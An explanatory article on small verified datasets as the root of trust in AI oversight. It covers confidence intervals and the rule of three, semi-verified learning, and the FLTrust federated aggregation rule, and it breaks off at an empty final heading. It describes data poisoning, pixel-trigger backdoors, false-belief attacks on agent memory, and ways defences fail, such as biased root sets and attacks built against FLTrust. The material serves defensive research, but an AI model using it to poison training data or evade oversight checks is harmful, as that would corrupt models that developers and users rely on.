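# Small trusted datasets as the root of trust in AI oversight

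## What a trusted dataset is and what it is used for

A trusted dataset, or trusted set, is a small collection of verified examples used to judge other data, models or labels. Suppose a company wants a model that reads customers' messages and flags attempts at fraud. It has a million old messages, each labeled "fraud" or "harmless" by outside contractors or an older model. Checking one label properly means calling the customer and going through the account, so nobody will check a million. Two investigators have checked 300 messages this way, and the company treats those labels as correct. Most of what it can learn about the reliability of the other 999,700 labels depends on these 300.

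Researchers have many names for such a set: root dataset, clean base set, verified data, calibration set, gold set. It matters for AI oversight, the work people do to find out how an AI system behaves and to correct it, from labelling its training data to testing it and monitoring it in use. AI systems produce far more than people can read, so developers hand much of this work to other AI systems. One model labels data for another, and a third monitors the result. Each check then needs its own check, and the chain has to end somewhere, often at a few hundred examples that a person has looked at.

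Computer security calls such a stopping point a *root of trust*. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), from an industry standards body, uses the term for the components of a computer that must work correctly without outside supervision, because their misbehaviour might go unnoticed. When the machine starts, the root measures the next piece of software before handing over control, and that software can measure the piece after it. Trust in each piece therefore depends on the root, which nothing else checks. The company's 300 labels have the same position. If the investigators misunderstood what counts as fraud, every later step will inherit the mistake and none will detect it.

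The comparison is loose in one respect. A computer checks software by comparing its digital fingerprint with an expected value, which reveals even a small alteration at once. Drawing conclusions about a million messages from 300 labeled ones requires statistical inference, which can fail even when all 300 labels are right.

Labels can be wrong because of carelessness or an attack. Poisoning means altering training data, or the updates that participants send in during training, to make the resulting model misbehave. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have poisoned enough of a web-scale image collection, 0.01%, to reach their goal by buying expired internet domains that the collection still pointed to. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular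 trigger. In an example from the glossary of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the trigger is a small square of white pixels. The model classifies pictures normally unless they contain the square, in which case it gives the label that the attacker chose. The model passes ordinary accuracy tests because they contain no such squares.

### Four jobs

**Choosing between rival explanations.** A large and partly unreliable dataset can fit more than one explanation of what its labels mean. Some of the company's labels mark a request to send a refund to a new bank account as fraud, and others mark the same request as harmless. Following the majority doesn't help if one careless contractor, or an attacker, supplied most of the labels. Suppose the two explanations imply different labels for a tenth of all messages. Then about 30 of the 300 checked messages will fall where they differ, and the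 investigators' labels on those 30 will usually be enough to choose between them. The theory of learning from partly trusted data starts from the observation that unchecked data can narrow the possible explanations to a short list, and a few verified points can then be enough to choose from it.

**Trusted data can give a reference direction for training.** Each batch of training data pushes a model's internal numbers in some direction. A developer can compute the direction in which the trusted examples push and compare everything else with it. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) gives an example from federated learning, where several participants train a shared model by sending their changes to a central server without sharing their data. The server held back 1,000 clean images, 100 from each class. In every round, it trained its own copy of the model on them, discarded any participant's change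 that pointed away from the resulting change, and rescaled the rest so that no participant could dominate by sending a very large one. It used the trusted images only to judge participants' changes, not to update the shared model. Other methods train on trusted examples directly. Some backdoor defences retrain a suspect model on clean examples. In weak-to-strong training, where a less capable model supplies most of the labels, a small stock of correct labels can keep the student from copying its teacher's mistakes.

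**Setting a threshold.** The company's fraud model gives each message a score from 0 to 100, and the company has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. With enough checked harmless messages, it can find the score that only 2% of them exceed and set the threshold there. The 2% is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that trigger the alarm. Using known answers to set a threshold or correct a measured rate is called calibration. Developers who run monitors on AI agents' actions also have to choose a threshold, but for harmful actions instead of fraud.

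**Measuring another system's errors.** The company can run its older model on the 300 messages and count its mistakes. Researchers similarly use human labels to correct an AI judge (a model that grades other models' answers), score coding models on an expert-checked benchmark, or keep a test set hidden and let competitors submit answers to it.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the use. Thirty relevant messages may be enough to choose between two rules, but 300 are far too few to measure the rate of a failure that happens once in a thousand messages.

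### Four properties

Size gets the most attention because checking costs money. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) mentions a collection of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. Defences against poisoning have assumed between 100 and 1,000 clean examples, though one assumed a fifth of the training data, which is 10,000 images on a standard benchmark of 50,000.

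Han and colleagues used a verified set of 22 images: two clean images from each of ten classes and two that an inspector had confirmed as poisoned. Their program flagged any training image that resembled the poisoned pair more than the clean ones. Against three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images while discarding less than 2% of the training data. It was less effective against four backdoor attacks, where the trigger still worked on 13% to 46% of test images. The program compared images using a network trained on a separate public collection with 100 classes. The method also depends on that collection being trustworthy, so its root of trust is much larger than 22 images.

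Purity is the share of the trusted set that is correct and free of tampering. Small sets leave little room for error. Han and colleagues report tests by Zeng and colleagues in which five defences of this kind failed once less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. One detector with a clean set of 100 images did worse than random guessing when a single image was bad. Manual inspection does not always help, since professional annotators in the same tests missed over 86% of the correctly labelled images that an attacker had poisoned by subtly changing their pixels.

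A trusted set's representativeness is how closely it matches the cases on which people will use the method. If the investigators looked only at messages that customers had complained about, one can learn little from their 300 labels about frauds that nobody noticed. In the *SAGE* experiments, the spread of the clean examples over the classes mattered more than their number. The program wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when it had the same number of clean examples from each class, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the examples were picked at random. This is less surprising given that twenty images drawn at random from ten equally large classes leave, on average, about one class with no example. For measuring an overall error rate, though, a random sample is the right choice, because a set balanced by hand will give a skewed figure unless someone reweights it.

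The last property is independence from the system under judgement. Had the older model drafted the 300 labels for the investigators to approve, some of its mistakes would probably have survived, and a test of that model against those labels would miss them. Independence matters even more when someone is trying to deceive the system. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) studies AI agents that store what they read as beliefs, while an attacker plants false statements for them to read. With three ways of updating beliefs, the agent eventually gave in every time, either to the volume of false statements or to their confident wording. When the agent instead capped its trust according to the channel a statement came through, which the attacker could not control, 50 false statements failed to outweigh 4 trusted ones. The protection held only while the attacker's channel had a trust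 level of 0.5 or less on a scale up to 1. The experimenters assigned those levels themselves, so the experiment shows the value of an independent root without showing how to get one.

Independence also requires keeping the messages secret and limiting their reuse. A model that has trained on the 300 messages can score perfectly on them and still do poorly on everything else. Even if the messages stay secret, a company that adjusts its model after each test and keeps whatever raises the score will slowly fit the model to the quirks of those 300.

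### How much a few hundred examples can show

Suppose the older model gets 30 of the 300 messages wrong, a measured error rate of 10%. Another 300 messages would have given a somewhat different figure. The usual measure of this wobble is the standard error, which for a measured rate *p* on *n* examples is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ).

Here the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or about 1.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so the true rate plausibly lies between 6.6% and 13.4%. The size of the full dataset, one million, does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is a small part of the whole, precision depends on how many examples the investigators checked and hardly at all on how many they left unchecked, so they can learn something useful about a huge dataset from a small trusted set. The margin shrinks with the square root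 of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

The formula works poorly when the error rate is close to 0 or 1. With no errors in 300, *p* and the standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, wrongly implying that the model never fails. Bowyer and colleagues also found that the standard intervals are generally too narrow for small sets. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend other intervals, including one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, which work better on small sets and are no harder to compute.

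For a run without failures, there is a simpler tool called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains it for surgeons reporting operations without complications. After *n* cases without a complication, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any higher failure rate would produce a run without failures less than one time in twenty. The approximation is good above about 30 trials.

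| Examples checked | 95% margin around a measured rate of 10% | Highest plausible rate after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 5.9 points | 3% |
| 300 | ± 3.4 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | ± 1.9 points | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | ± 1.1 points | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.6 points | 0.03% |

So 300 clean trials support the claim "below 1%", and "below 0.1%" takes 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to safety tests of AI models and adds a comparison between possible failure rates, which the rule leaves out. The same clean result is weaker evidence when the failures in question are rarer. If a model produces nothing harmful on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public set, the odds that its true rate of harm is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about a fourteenth of what they were, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall only to 77%.

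All these figures assume random sampling and correct labels. Making the dataset larger does not correct for wrong labels. If a model errs on 2% of messages and 3% of the trusted labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, the measured error rate will settle at about 4.9%. Checking ten times as many messages to the same standard will make the company's estimate more precise but no closer to 2%.

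Problems with sampling are harder to see. Related examples carry less information than unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many unrelated questions. The unit being counted also matters. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero failure counts from several AI developers. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted separate tasks with 30 attempts at each. It would be a mistake to treat both as the same *n* in the rule of three.

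Even a perfect random sample may fail to reveal tampering. If an attacker has altered 0.01% of the company's million messages, or 100 of them, a random sample of 300 will miss all 100 about 97% of the time. The company can then correctly say that less than 1% of the messages are poisoned, but this may be irrelevant if 100 are enough for the attack.

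## How a few verified points can identify the right answer in untrusted data

The company's 300 checked messages are too few to catch rare tampering, but they can be very useful when the other 999,700 contain good information mixed with bad. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) formalized this situation and named it semi-verified learning. A learner receives *n* data points. An unknown share α of them is genuine, drawn independently from the distribution the learner wants to know about. The rest can be anything, including points an attacker chose after seeing the genuine ones. The learner also receives *k* verified points, known to come from that distribution, where *k* is much smaller than *n*. The task is to estimate some property of the distribution, such as its mean.

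Most earlier work assumed that a majority of the data was genuine. Charikar and colleagues studied what a learner can do when the genuine fraction, α, is a half or less.

### Why bad data can leave a short list

Suppose 1,000 measurements form two clusters of 500, centred on 0 and 10, with the same shape and spread. One cluster is genuine and an attacker made the other, so α is 1/2. The data would look exactly the same whichever cluster was genuine. A method that returns 0 is right in one case and wrong in the other, and a coin flip is wrong half the time in both. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because it only makes both clusters bigger.

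*Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) derives the same limit by counting samples. If an attacker can corrupt *k* of *N* samples, the problem is at least as hard as one with *N* − 2*k* clean samples. If 400 of 1,000 measurements are bad, a learner can do no better than with 200 clean ones, and if 500 are bad, it can do no better than with no data.

Still, the two clusters rule out almost every answer except 0 and 10, so a learner allowed to give two answers can guarantee that one of them is right. Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced this idea in 2008 as list-decodable learning, in which the learner returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which must be accurate.

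The list can be short because each candidate must be supported by enough of the data. If α is 0.1, the genuine cluster has 100 of the 1,000 measurements, and the attacker can use the other 900 to build at most nine decoys of the same size. Fakes scattered thinly elsewhere don't form a large enough cluster to be a candidate, and fakes hidden inside the genuine cluster can't move its mean very far.

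Real clusters have overlapping tails, so the limit on the number of candidates is a little looser. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches an argument for Gaussian (bell-shaped) data that goes back to Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. If the candidate means are far enough apart, at least half of each candidate's bell curve lies in the region where it is taller than all the others. A plausible candidate's region must therefore hold at least α/2 of all the data. The regions don't overlap, so their shares add up to at most 1. This limits the number of candidates to 2/α in any number of dimensions, or 20 when α is 0.1.

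### From a list to one answer

A single verified measurement is enough to choose between cluster centres at 0 and 10. Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 1, and the learner picks the centre nearer to the measurement. If the genuine centre is 0, the learner chooses wrongly only when the measurement is above 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

The choice gets harder as the clusters move closer together. With several verified measurements, the learner can compare their average with the midpoint between the two centres. The average of *k* measurements has a standard deviation of 1/√*k*, which gives these figures:

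| Distance between centres, in standard deviations | Chance that one verified point misleads | Verified points for an error of about 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3 |
| 2 | 16% | 9 |
| 1 | 31% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 144 |

Halving the distance between two candidates quadruples the number of verified points needed to tell them apart. Listing the candidates also gets harder, since two equal bell curves merge into a single hump once their centres are within two standard deviations of each other. Charikar and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by placing a fake cluster right next to the real one. A learner then has to merge the two or risk splitting the real one. However, confusing two close candidates causes only a small error. For example, mistaking 0 for 0.5 gives an error of 0.5.

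*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) proves that a single trusted example can be enough to filter out grossly corrupted data. A developer fits a model to every possible subset of a certain size and keeps the subset whose model does best on the trusted examples. As the corruption becomes arbitrarily large, this selection rejects every corrupted example, as long as there are enough clean examples to fill a subset.

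Longer lists need surprisingly few extra verified points. Suppose one of *m* candidates is exactly right and all of them are at least *g* standard deviations apart. The chance that a particular wrong candidate beats the right one is at most exp(−*kg*²/8), and there are fewer than *m* wrong candidates. To keep the total risk below δ, it is enough to have

*k* = 8 ln(*m*/δ) / *g*².

With *g* = 2 and a 1% risk, choosing among 10 candidates takes 14 verified points, choosing among 1,000 takes 24, and choosing among a million takes 37. This is why Charikar and colleagues expect about log(*m*) verified points to be enough for *m* candidates.

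They also show how to go in the other direction, from a method that uses verified points to a list of candidate answers. If a method needs *k* verified points and the learner has none, the learner can repeatedly draw *k* points at random from the untrusted data, treat them as verified, and record the method's answer. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, all *k* points will be genuine with probability of about α*ᵏ*, so after roughly (1/α)*ᵏ* attempts, at least one answer probably came from genuine points only. With α = 0.1, three verified points can therefore replace a list of about 1,000 candidates, and ten can replace a list of about ten billion.

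### What the untrusted data adds

In the example with two clusters, the learner could also have ignored the 1,000 measurements and averaged the verified ones. The untrusted data becomes valuable when each point is a long list of numbers, such as the 10,000 numbers a program might use to represent a message or an image. If each number has standard deviation σ, the average of *k* verified points typically misses the true mean by σ√(*d*/*k*), where *d* is the length of the list. With 100 verified points and lists of 10,000 numbers, the error is 10σ.

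Choosing between two candidates avoids most of this noise, because only the verified points' positions along the line joining the candidates matter. The other 9,999 directions don't affect the choice, so the table above holds in any number of dimensions. The hard part, finding candidates in a huge space, relies on the untrusted data, and the verified points are needed only to choose between them.

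To find the candidates, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues first gives every data point its own estimate of the mean. A penalty keeps all the estimates inside a small ellipsoid, so a fake point can influence the other points' estimates only by stretching the ellipsoid. The algorithm then checks, for each point, whether some average of at least α*n*/2 estimates fits it nearly as well as its own estimate does. Genuine points usually pass because many other points are like them. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail and repeats the procedure until the ellipsoid is small enough. Finally, it groups the estimates into clusters and returns one candidate for each.

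Suppose the genuine data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and *n* is at least *d*/α. Then, with high probability, the list contains on the order of 1/α candidates, and the best one misses the true mean by at most a constant times

σ √( log(2/α) / α ).

If at least 51% of the data is genuine, a single candidate is enough.

At α = 0.1, 1/√α is about 3.2, and the logarithmic factor raises it to 5.5, so the bound is a few standard deviations times an unspecified constant. This is poor in one dimension, where a single verified measurement is usually only about one standard deviation off. But in 10,000 dimensions, a single verified point typically lies 100σ from the mean. Ignoring constants and logarithms, averaging *k* verified points alone matches an error of σ/√α when *k* reaches α*d*, or 1,000 points here. The untrusted data helps when there are many fewer verified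 points than that, but with many more, the learner can do better by ignoring it.

The bound does not improve as *n* grows, because the number of points the attacker controls grows too. Later work reduced the dependence on α. *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) restates one such theorem, which guarantees at most 4/α candidates and an error proportional to 1/α^(1/*t*), where the user chooses *t*. At α = 0.1, raising *t* from 2 to 4 reduces this factor from 3.2 to 1.8, but the required amount of data grows roughly as *dᵗ*.

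### Ten reviews each

Means are a convenient test case, but much untrusted data consists of people's judgements. In *A Data Prism*, Meister and Valiant (2017) imagine a company with a large market survey in which each customer rated a few random products. The company wants to know what full-time students think of the products, but the survey didn't record who was a student. It can hire some students to rate a small random selection of products. How many ratings does it need to recover the students' opinions of all the products?

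In their model there are *n* items, each with a true yes-or-no value, and each reviewer judges *r* random items. A share α of the reviewers is good, and their answers are wrong independently with probability *p*. The others can answer however they like, even in coordination. Meister and Valiant prove that a learner can recover all but a small fraction ε of the values if

α > 1 / (2 − 2*p*)*ʳ*.

The number of verified answers needed depends on ε, *r* and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on *n*. If each reviewer judges 10 items and good reviewers make no mistakes, just over 1 good reviewer in 1,024 is enough. If good reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, the required share rises to about 1 in 357.

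The proof considers sets of *r* items, each with 2*ʳ* possible combinations of yes and no answers. For each set, the learner keeps only the combinations that more than 1/2*ʳ* of its reviewers gave. The true combination is kept because the good reviewers alone give it often enough when α is above the threshold. At least one other combination is dropped, since the 2*ʳ* combinations cannot all have a share above 1/2*ʳ*. Together, the exclusions from all the sets leave a limited number of clusters of similar solutions, however many items there are.

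In one example, the true answer for every item is "yes", and for every pair of items the survey allows only "both yes" or "both no". The items are therefore either all "yes" or all "no", and one verified answer decides between them. In another example, the survey rules out only the case where all *r* answers are "no". Any solution with up to *r* − 1 items marked "no" then fits, and finding the correct one would take a number of verified answers proportional to *n*, which is why the theorem allows a small fraction of errors.

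The threshold cannot be lower. When α equals the threshold, the bad reviewers can arrange their answers so that every combination is equally common for every set of items, which leaves the survey with no information.

The theorem is much less practical than "1 in 1,024" suggests, because it requires on the order of *nʳ* reviewers. If each reviewer checks 10 of 1,000 items, that is 10³⁰ reviewers, far more people than have ever lived. If each checks only 2, it is about a million, but more than a quarter of them must be good. The required number of verified answers also includes a factor of 2²*ʳ*, which is about a million at *r* = 10, so the fast algorithm would need more verified answers than there are items unless the catalogue were enormous. Meister and Valiant give a second bound, in which the number of verified answers grows only in proportion to *r*. For *r* = 10, 5% errors and a 5% risk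 of failure, that number is about 660 times an unspecified constant, but the method behind this bound seems to need at least *nʳ* steps.

### Better accuracy from a longer list

Until late 2025, every list-decodable method for estimating a Gaussian mean had an error of at least order √log(1/α) standard deviations, where α is the share of the data that is genuine. √log(1/α) is about 1.5 at α = 0.1 and grows as α shrinks. The earlier proofs relied on finding a subset of the data that overlapped enough with the genuine points. Such a subset can be badly skewed even if every point in it is genuine. For example, the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the true mean.

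Chen and colleagues, in November 2025, showed that a learner can reach any error ε, measured in standard deviations, by accepting a longer list. The list needs at most

*L* = exp( O( log²(1/α) / ε² ) )

candidates, where O(·) hides a constant factor. They also proved that no method can manage with a list of a smaller order in the exponent. The length does not depend on the dimension, and before their work nobody knew whether any dimension-independent list could be this accurate.

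About log(*L*)/ε² verified points are therefore enough to bring the learner's error down to ε. The learner chooses among the candidates by running a tournament. For every two candidates at least 4ε apart, it projects the verified points onto the line joining them and checks which side of the midpoint their average falls on. The candidate on that side wins. Some candidate lies within ε of the truth, and with high probability it wins all its matches. Any other undefeated candidate must be within 4ε of it, because otherwise the two would have been compared and one would have lost. The learner can therefore return any undefeated candidate, which adds at most a few multiples of ε to the error.

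This partly answers a question that Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) had posed three months earlier in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*. They studied data in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case in which this probability is 0 for a few points and close to 1 for the rest. They wanted to find the optimal rate, the smallest error that any method can guarantee. For data confined to a ball, they showed that a simple method achieves this rate up to a constant factor. It discards every point whose probability of being corrupt is above a chosen cut-off and averages the others. Using the discarded points as well could reduce the error by at most that factor.

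The same method fails for high-dimensional Gaussian data. It would discard all the untrusted points and leave a squared error of about *d*/*k*, which grows without limit as the dimension *d* rises. But Charikar and colleagues had already shown that a learner can avoid this growth. Chaudhuri and colleagues concluded that describing such cases requires new measures of robustness.

Chen and colleagues show that the error can become arbitrarily small with a number of verified points that does not depend on the dimension, but they do not determine the smallest sufficient number. Their upper bound on that number is of order log²(1/α)/ε⁴. Their lower bound on the length of the list, combined with drawing *k* untrusted points at random, implies that in high dimensions a learner needs at least on the order of log(1/α)/ε² verified points. At α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, with all constants set to 1, these formulas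 give 85 and 9 points. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems, describes it as largely unclear whether fast algorithms can reach the best rates when data quality varies in this way.

The new method also needs an impractical number of untrusted points, at least exp(*L*). With α = 0.1, ε = 1 and the hidden constant set to 1, *L* is about 200 and exp(*L*) is more than 10⁸⁶. The running time is polynomial in the dimension for fixed α and ε, but for now the result shows only what is possible in principle. It also covers only Gaussian data whose shape the learner already knows.

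### What fails when an assumption fails

These theorems assume that the verified points come from the right distribution, that none of them is false, and that enough of the untrusted data is genuine.

If the verified points come from a slightly different source, the list is still good, because the learner made it without them, but the learner may choose the wrong answer from it. With clusters at 0 and 10, verified measurements that average 3 instead of 0 still lead to the right answer. If they average 6, the learner picks 10, and more measurements from the same source only make the mistake look more certain. Choosing from a list can therefore give the right answer despite a bias of up to half the distance between candidates, whereas a plain average would be off by the full bias. In the market survey, the verified products have to be a random selection. If the hired students rate only popular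 products, their ratings can't help the company choose between two solutions that differ only on obscure ones. Biased root data causes a similar problem in federated learning.

False verified points also affect the choice of candidate but not the list of candidates. How much damage they do depends on the method of choosing. Replacing one of ten verified measurements around 0 with the value 100 moves their average to about 10, and the learner picks the wrong cluster. A majority vote, in which each verified point counts for the nearest candidate, would still pick the right one with four false points out of ten. It tolerates fewer false points as the candidates get closer, because more honest points then fall nearer the wrong candidate. With many verified points, a vote can tolerate up to about 40% false ones when the candidates are two standard deviations apart, but only about 16% when they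 are half a standard deviation apart. Backdoor defences use their trusted sets to make much finer distinctions, and can fail with far fewer false examples.

If too little of the untrusted data is genuine, the list of candidates may not include the right answer. The algorithm of Charikar and colleagues takes α as an input. If a learner sets it to 10% when the true share is 2%, the algorithm may discard the genuine cluster as outliers, because it looks for neighbors amounting to 5% of the data around each point. The learner will then use the verified points to pick the least bad of several wrong candidates. Comparing the candidates with each other won't reveal the problem, but checking whether the winner fits the verified points may. For example, if the candidates are 0 and 10 and the verified measurements lie around 25, the right answer is missing from the list.

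In practice the learner isn't told α, but can estimate it by auditing a random sample of the mixed data. The method in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) also relies on an audit. It assumes that every point has a rough score for how likely it is to be genuine, and that an auditor has labelled a small subset exactly. It uses the scores' errors on the audited points to correct a measure of distance between distributions, so that the measure approximates its value on the clean data alone. In their experiments, generative models trained this way on heavily contaminated mixtures recovered the clean distribution. The method makes this correction instead of choosing from a list, but unlike the semi-verified model, it needs a score for every untrusted point.

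## FLTrust and the server's hundred examples

The learners in the previous section could look at the untrusted data, but in federated learning the server never sees it. Suppose a hundred companies want to train one fraud-detection model together without showing each other their customers' messages. A central server sends each company a copy of the current model. Each company, or *client*, trains its copy on its own messages for a few steps and sends back only its update, the resulting change in the model's numbers. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

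Clients can also be phones, hospitals or cars. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) mentions that Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its phone keyboard Gboard, WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, and more than ten drug companies use it to look for new medicines. According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), the most common way to combine the updates is federated averaging (FedAvg), an average in which clients with more data count for more.

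Keeping the data with the clients protects it only partly. In *Federated Art Chase*, the server inferred from a single update which kinds of drawing a client had trained on. Federated learning also makes bad data harder to find, because the server can't check whether an update came from honest training. An attacker may have taken over some of the clients or created fake ones, and averaging the updates doesn't protect the model. If 100 clients have equal amounts of data, and 99 of them send the value 1 for one of the model's parameters while the other sends −1,000, the average is about −9.

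### Comparing the updates with each other

An aggregation rule is called Byzantine-robust if it is meant to work even when some clients send arbitrary updates. Krum, from 2017, keeps one client's update and discards the rest. With *n* clients, of which at most *f* are malicious, it chooses the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. Trimmed mean, from 2018, treats each model parameter separately, dropping the *k* highest and *k* lowest client values and averaging the rest. The median rule takes the middle client value for each parameter. All three rules require a majority of clients to be honest.

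They also need the malicious updates to stand out, which they often don't. Honest updates differ because the clients' data differ, so an attacker can send harmful values that fall within the honest range. Suppose five honest clients send −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for some number, so the median is 1. If two malicious clients both send −1, the median falls to 0, although an honest client sent −1 too. A small shift like this in each of 100,000 numbers can ruin a model.

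Cao and colleagues trace the weakness to the server's lack of a root of trust. Because any client could be malicious, the server can measure how typical an update is but can't determine whether it is right. The two equal clusters in the previous section were an extreme case of the same problem.

Robust rules can make a model less accurate even when nobody attacks, because they discard information from honest participants. In Cao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, plain averaging gave a model with 16% error, while trimmed mean gave 24%, the median 25% and Krum 54%.

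### The algorithm

FLTrust gives the server a trusted set of its own, the root dataset. In each round:

1. The server sends the current model to the clients. Each client *i* trains it on local data and returns an update *gᵢ*.
2. The server trains its own copy on the root dataset in the same way and obtains the server update *g*₀.
3. The server computes the cosine similarity between each *gᵢ* and *g*₀. This is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score TS*ᵢ* is this similarity, or 0 if the similarity is negative.
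4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of *g*₀.
5. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the result, multiplied by a learning rate, to the model.

As a formula, the combined update is

*g* = Σ TS*ᵢ* · (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*gᵢ*‖) · *gᵢ* / Σ TS*ᵢ*,

where ‖·‖ is the length of an update.

Suppose the model has only two numbers, the server update is (1, 0), and there are three clients.

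| Client | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| C | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.00, 0.96). Dividing by the total trust of 1.4 gives about (0.71, 0.69). A plain average of the three updates would have been (−2.07, 1.53), which moves the first number the wrong way because of client B.

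The server update did not change the second number, but the combined update raises it by 0.69. Clients can therefore teach the model things that the root dataset is too small to show. The protection is also weakest for these changes, because the root dataset supplies only one direction, and a model with 100,000 numbers has 99,999 others at right angles to it. For example, an update of (0.6, −0.8) would get the same trust score as client C's while pushing the second number in the opposite direction.

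### What 100 examples achieved

The team's experiments, presented in 2021, used five image datasets and one dataset of smartphone sensor readings from 30 people. For most datasets, there were 100 clients. By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples.

The table gives results on MNIST-0.5, a version of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. About half the training images of each digit go to one tenth of the clients and the rest are spread over the others, so the clients' data differ considerably. The middle column shows the result of the worst of four attacks meant to raise the error. One of these, the *adaptive* attack, was designed against FLTrust by someone with full knowledge of the system. The last column shows how often a backdoor attack worked.

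| Aggregation rule | Error without attack | Error under the worst attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 4% | 28% | 100% |
| Krum | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean | 6% | 23% | 2% |
| Median | 6% | 90% | 1% |
| FLTrust | 5% | 6% | 0% |

FedAvg appears more robust than the median here, but only because none of these attacks was designed against it. The median's 90% figure came from the attack designed against FLTrust, which did little harm to FLTrust itself.

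Across all six datasets, FLTrust's error under attack was at most 4 percentage points above FedAvg's error without an attack, and backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. Under the adaptive attack, FLTrust tolerated about 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the dataset, so it does not always need an honest majority.

When the server trained only on its own 100 images of digits, the error was 21%, against 5% for FLTrust. A hundred images were too few to train a good model but enough to judge the updates of 100 clients. Cao and colleagues also tried root datasets of 50 to 500 images and found that 100 were enough, with larger sets reducing the error only slightly.

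The FLTrust paper then tested variants of the algorithm, each with one part changed. Without clipping negative scores to zero, the error was 28% with no attack and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, most attacks still had little effect, but the backdoor attack, which relies on very large updates, raised the error to 94%.

Adding the server's own update to the average with a full trust score of 1 also raised the error rate, from 5% to 7% without an attack and from 6% to 94% under the adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues' explanation is that the root dataset is small and may not match the clients' data, so giving its update full weight reduces the honest clients' influence too much.

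### When the root dataset is unbalanced

In these experiments the server drew its 100 root examples at random from the clients' own clean data. A real server couldn't do this, because it has no access to that data. Cao and colleagues therefore also tested root datasets in which one digit was over-represented. These are the errors on MNIST-0.5:

| Share of the root dataset from one digit | Error without attack | Error under the adaptive attack |
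|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% |
| 20% | 5% | 7% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% |

With ten digits, 90% error is no better than guessing. When 80% of the root dataset is one digit, the other nine digits have 20 images between them, or about two each. The server update then presumably does little to help the model recognise those nine, so its angle to a client's update is no longer much evidence of whether the client is honest.

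A developer who evaluates the model only when nobody is attacking can easily miss that the root dataset has stopped protecting it. In the column without an attack, the error is 11% when 80% of the root dataset comes from one class, which is disappointing but could pass for an ordinary training problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, a root dataset with 60% from one class gave 15% error without an attack and 90% under the adaptive attack. On a set of tissue images from cancer patients, the figures were 13% and 89%.

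Random sampling is very unlikely to produce such an imbalance, since any one digit rarely makes up more than 20% of a random sample of 100. The danger comes from collecting whatever examples are easiest to get. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) found FLTrust the most consistent of the defences it tested, but also found the same sensitivity to bias in the root dataset. On data about customers' purchases, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% as the bias rose from 0.1 to 0.7.

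### What the theorem guarantees

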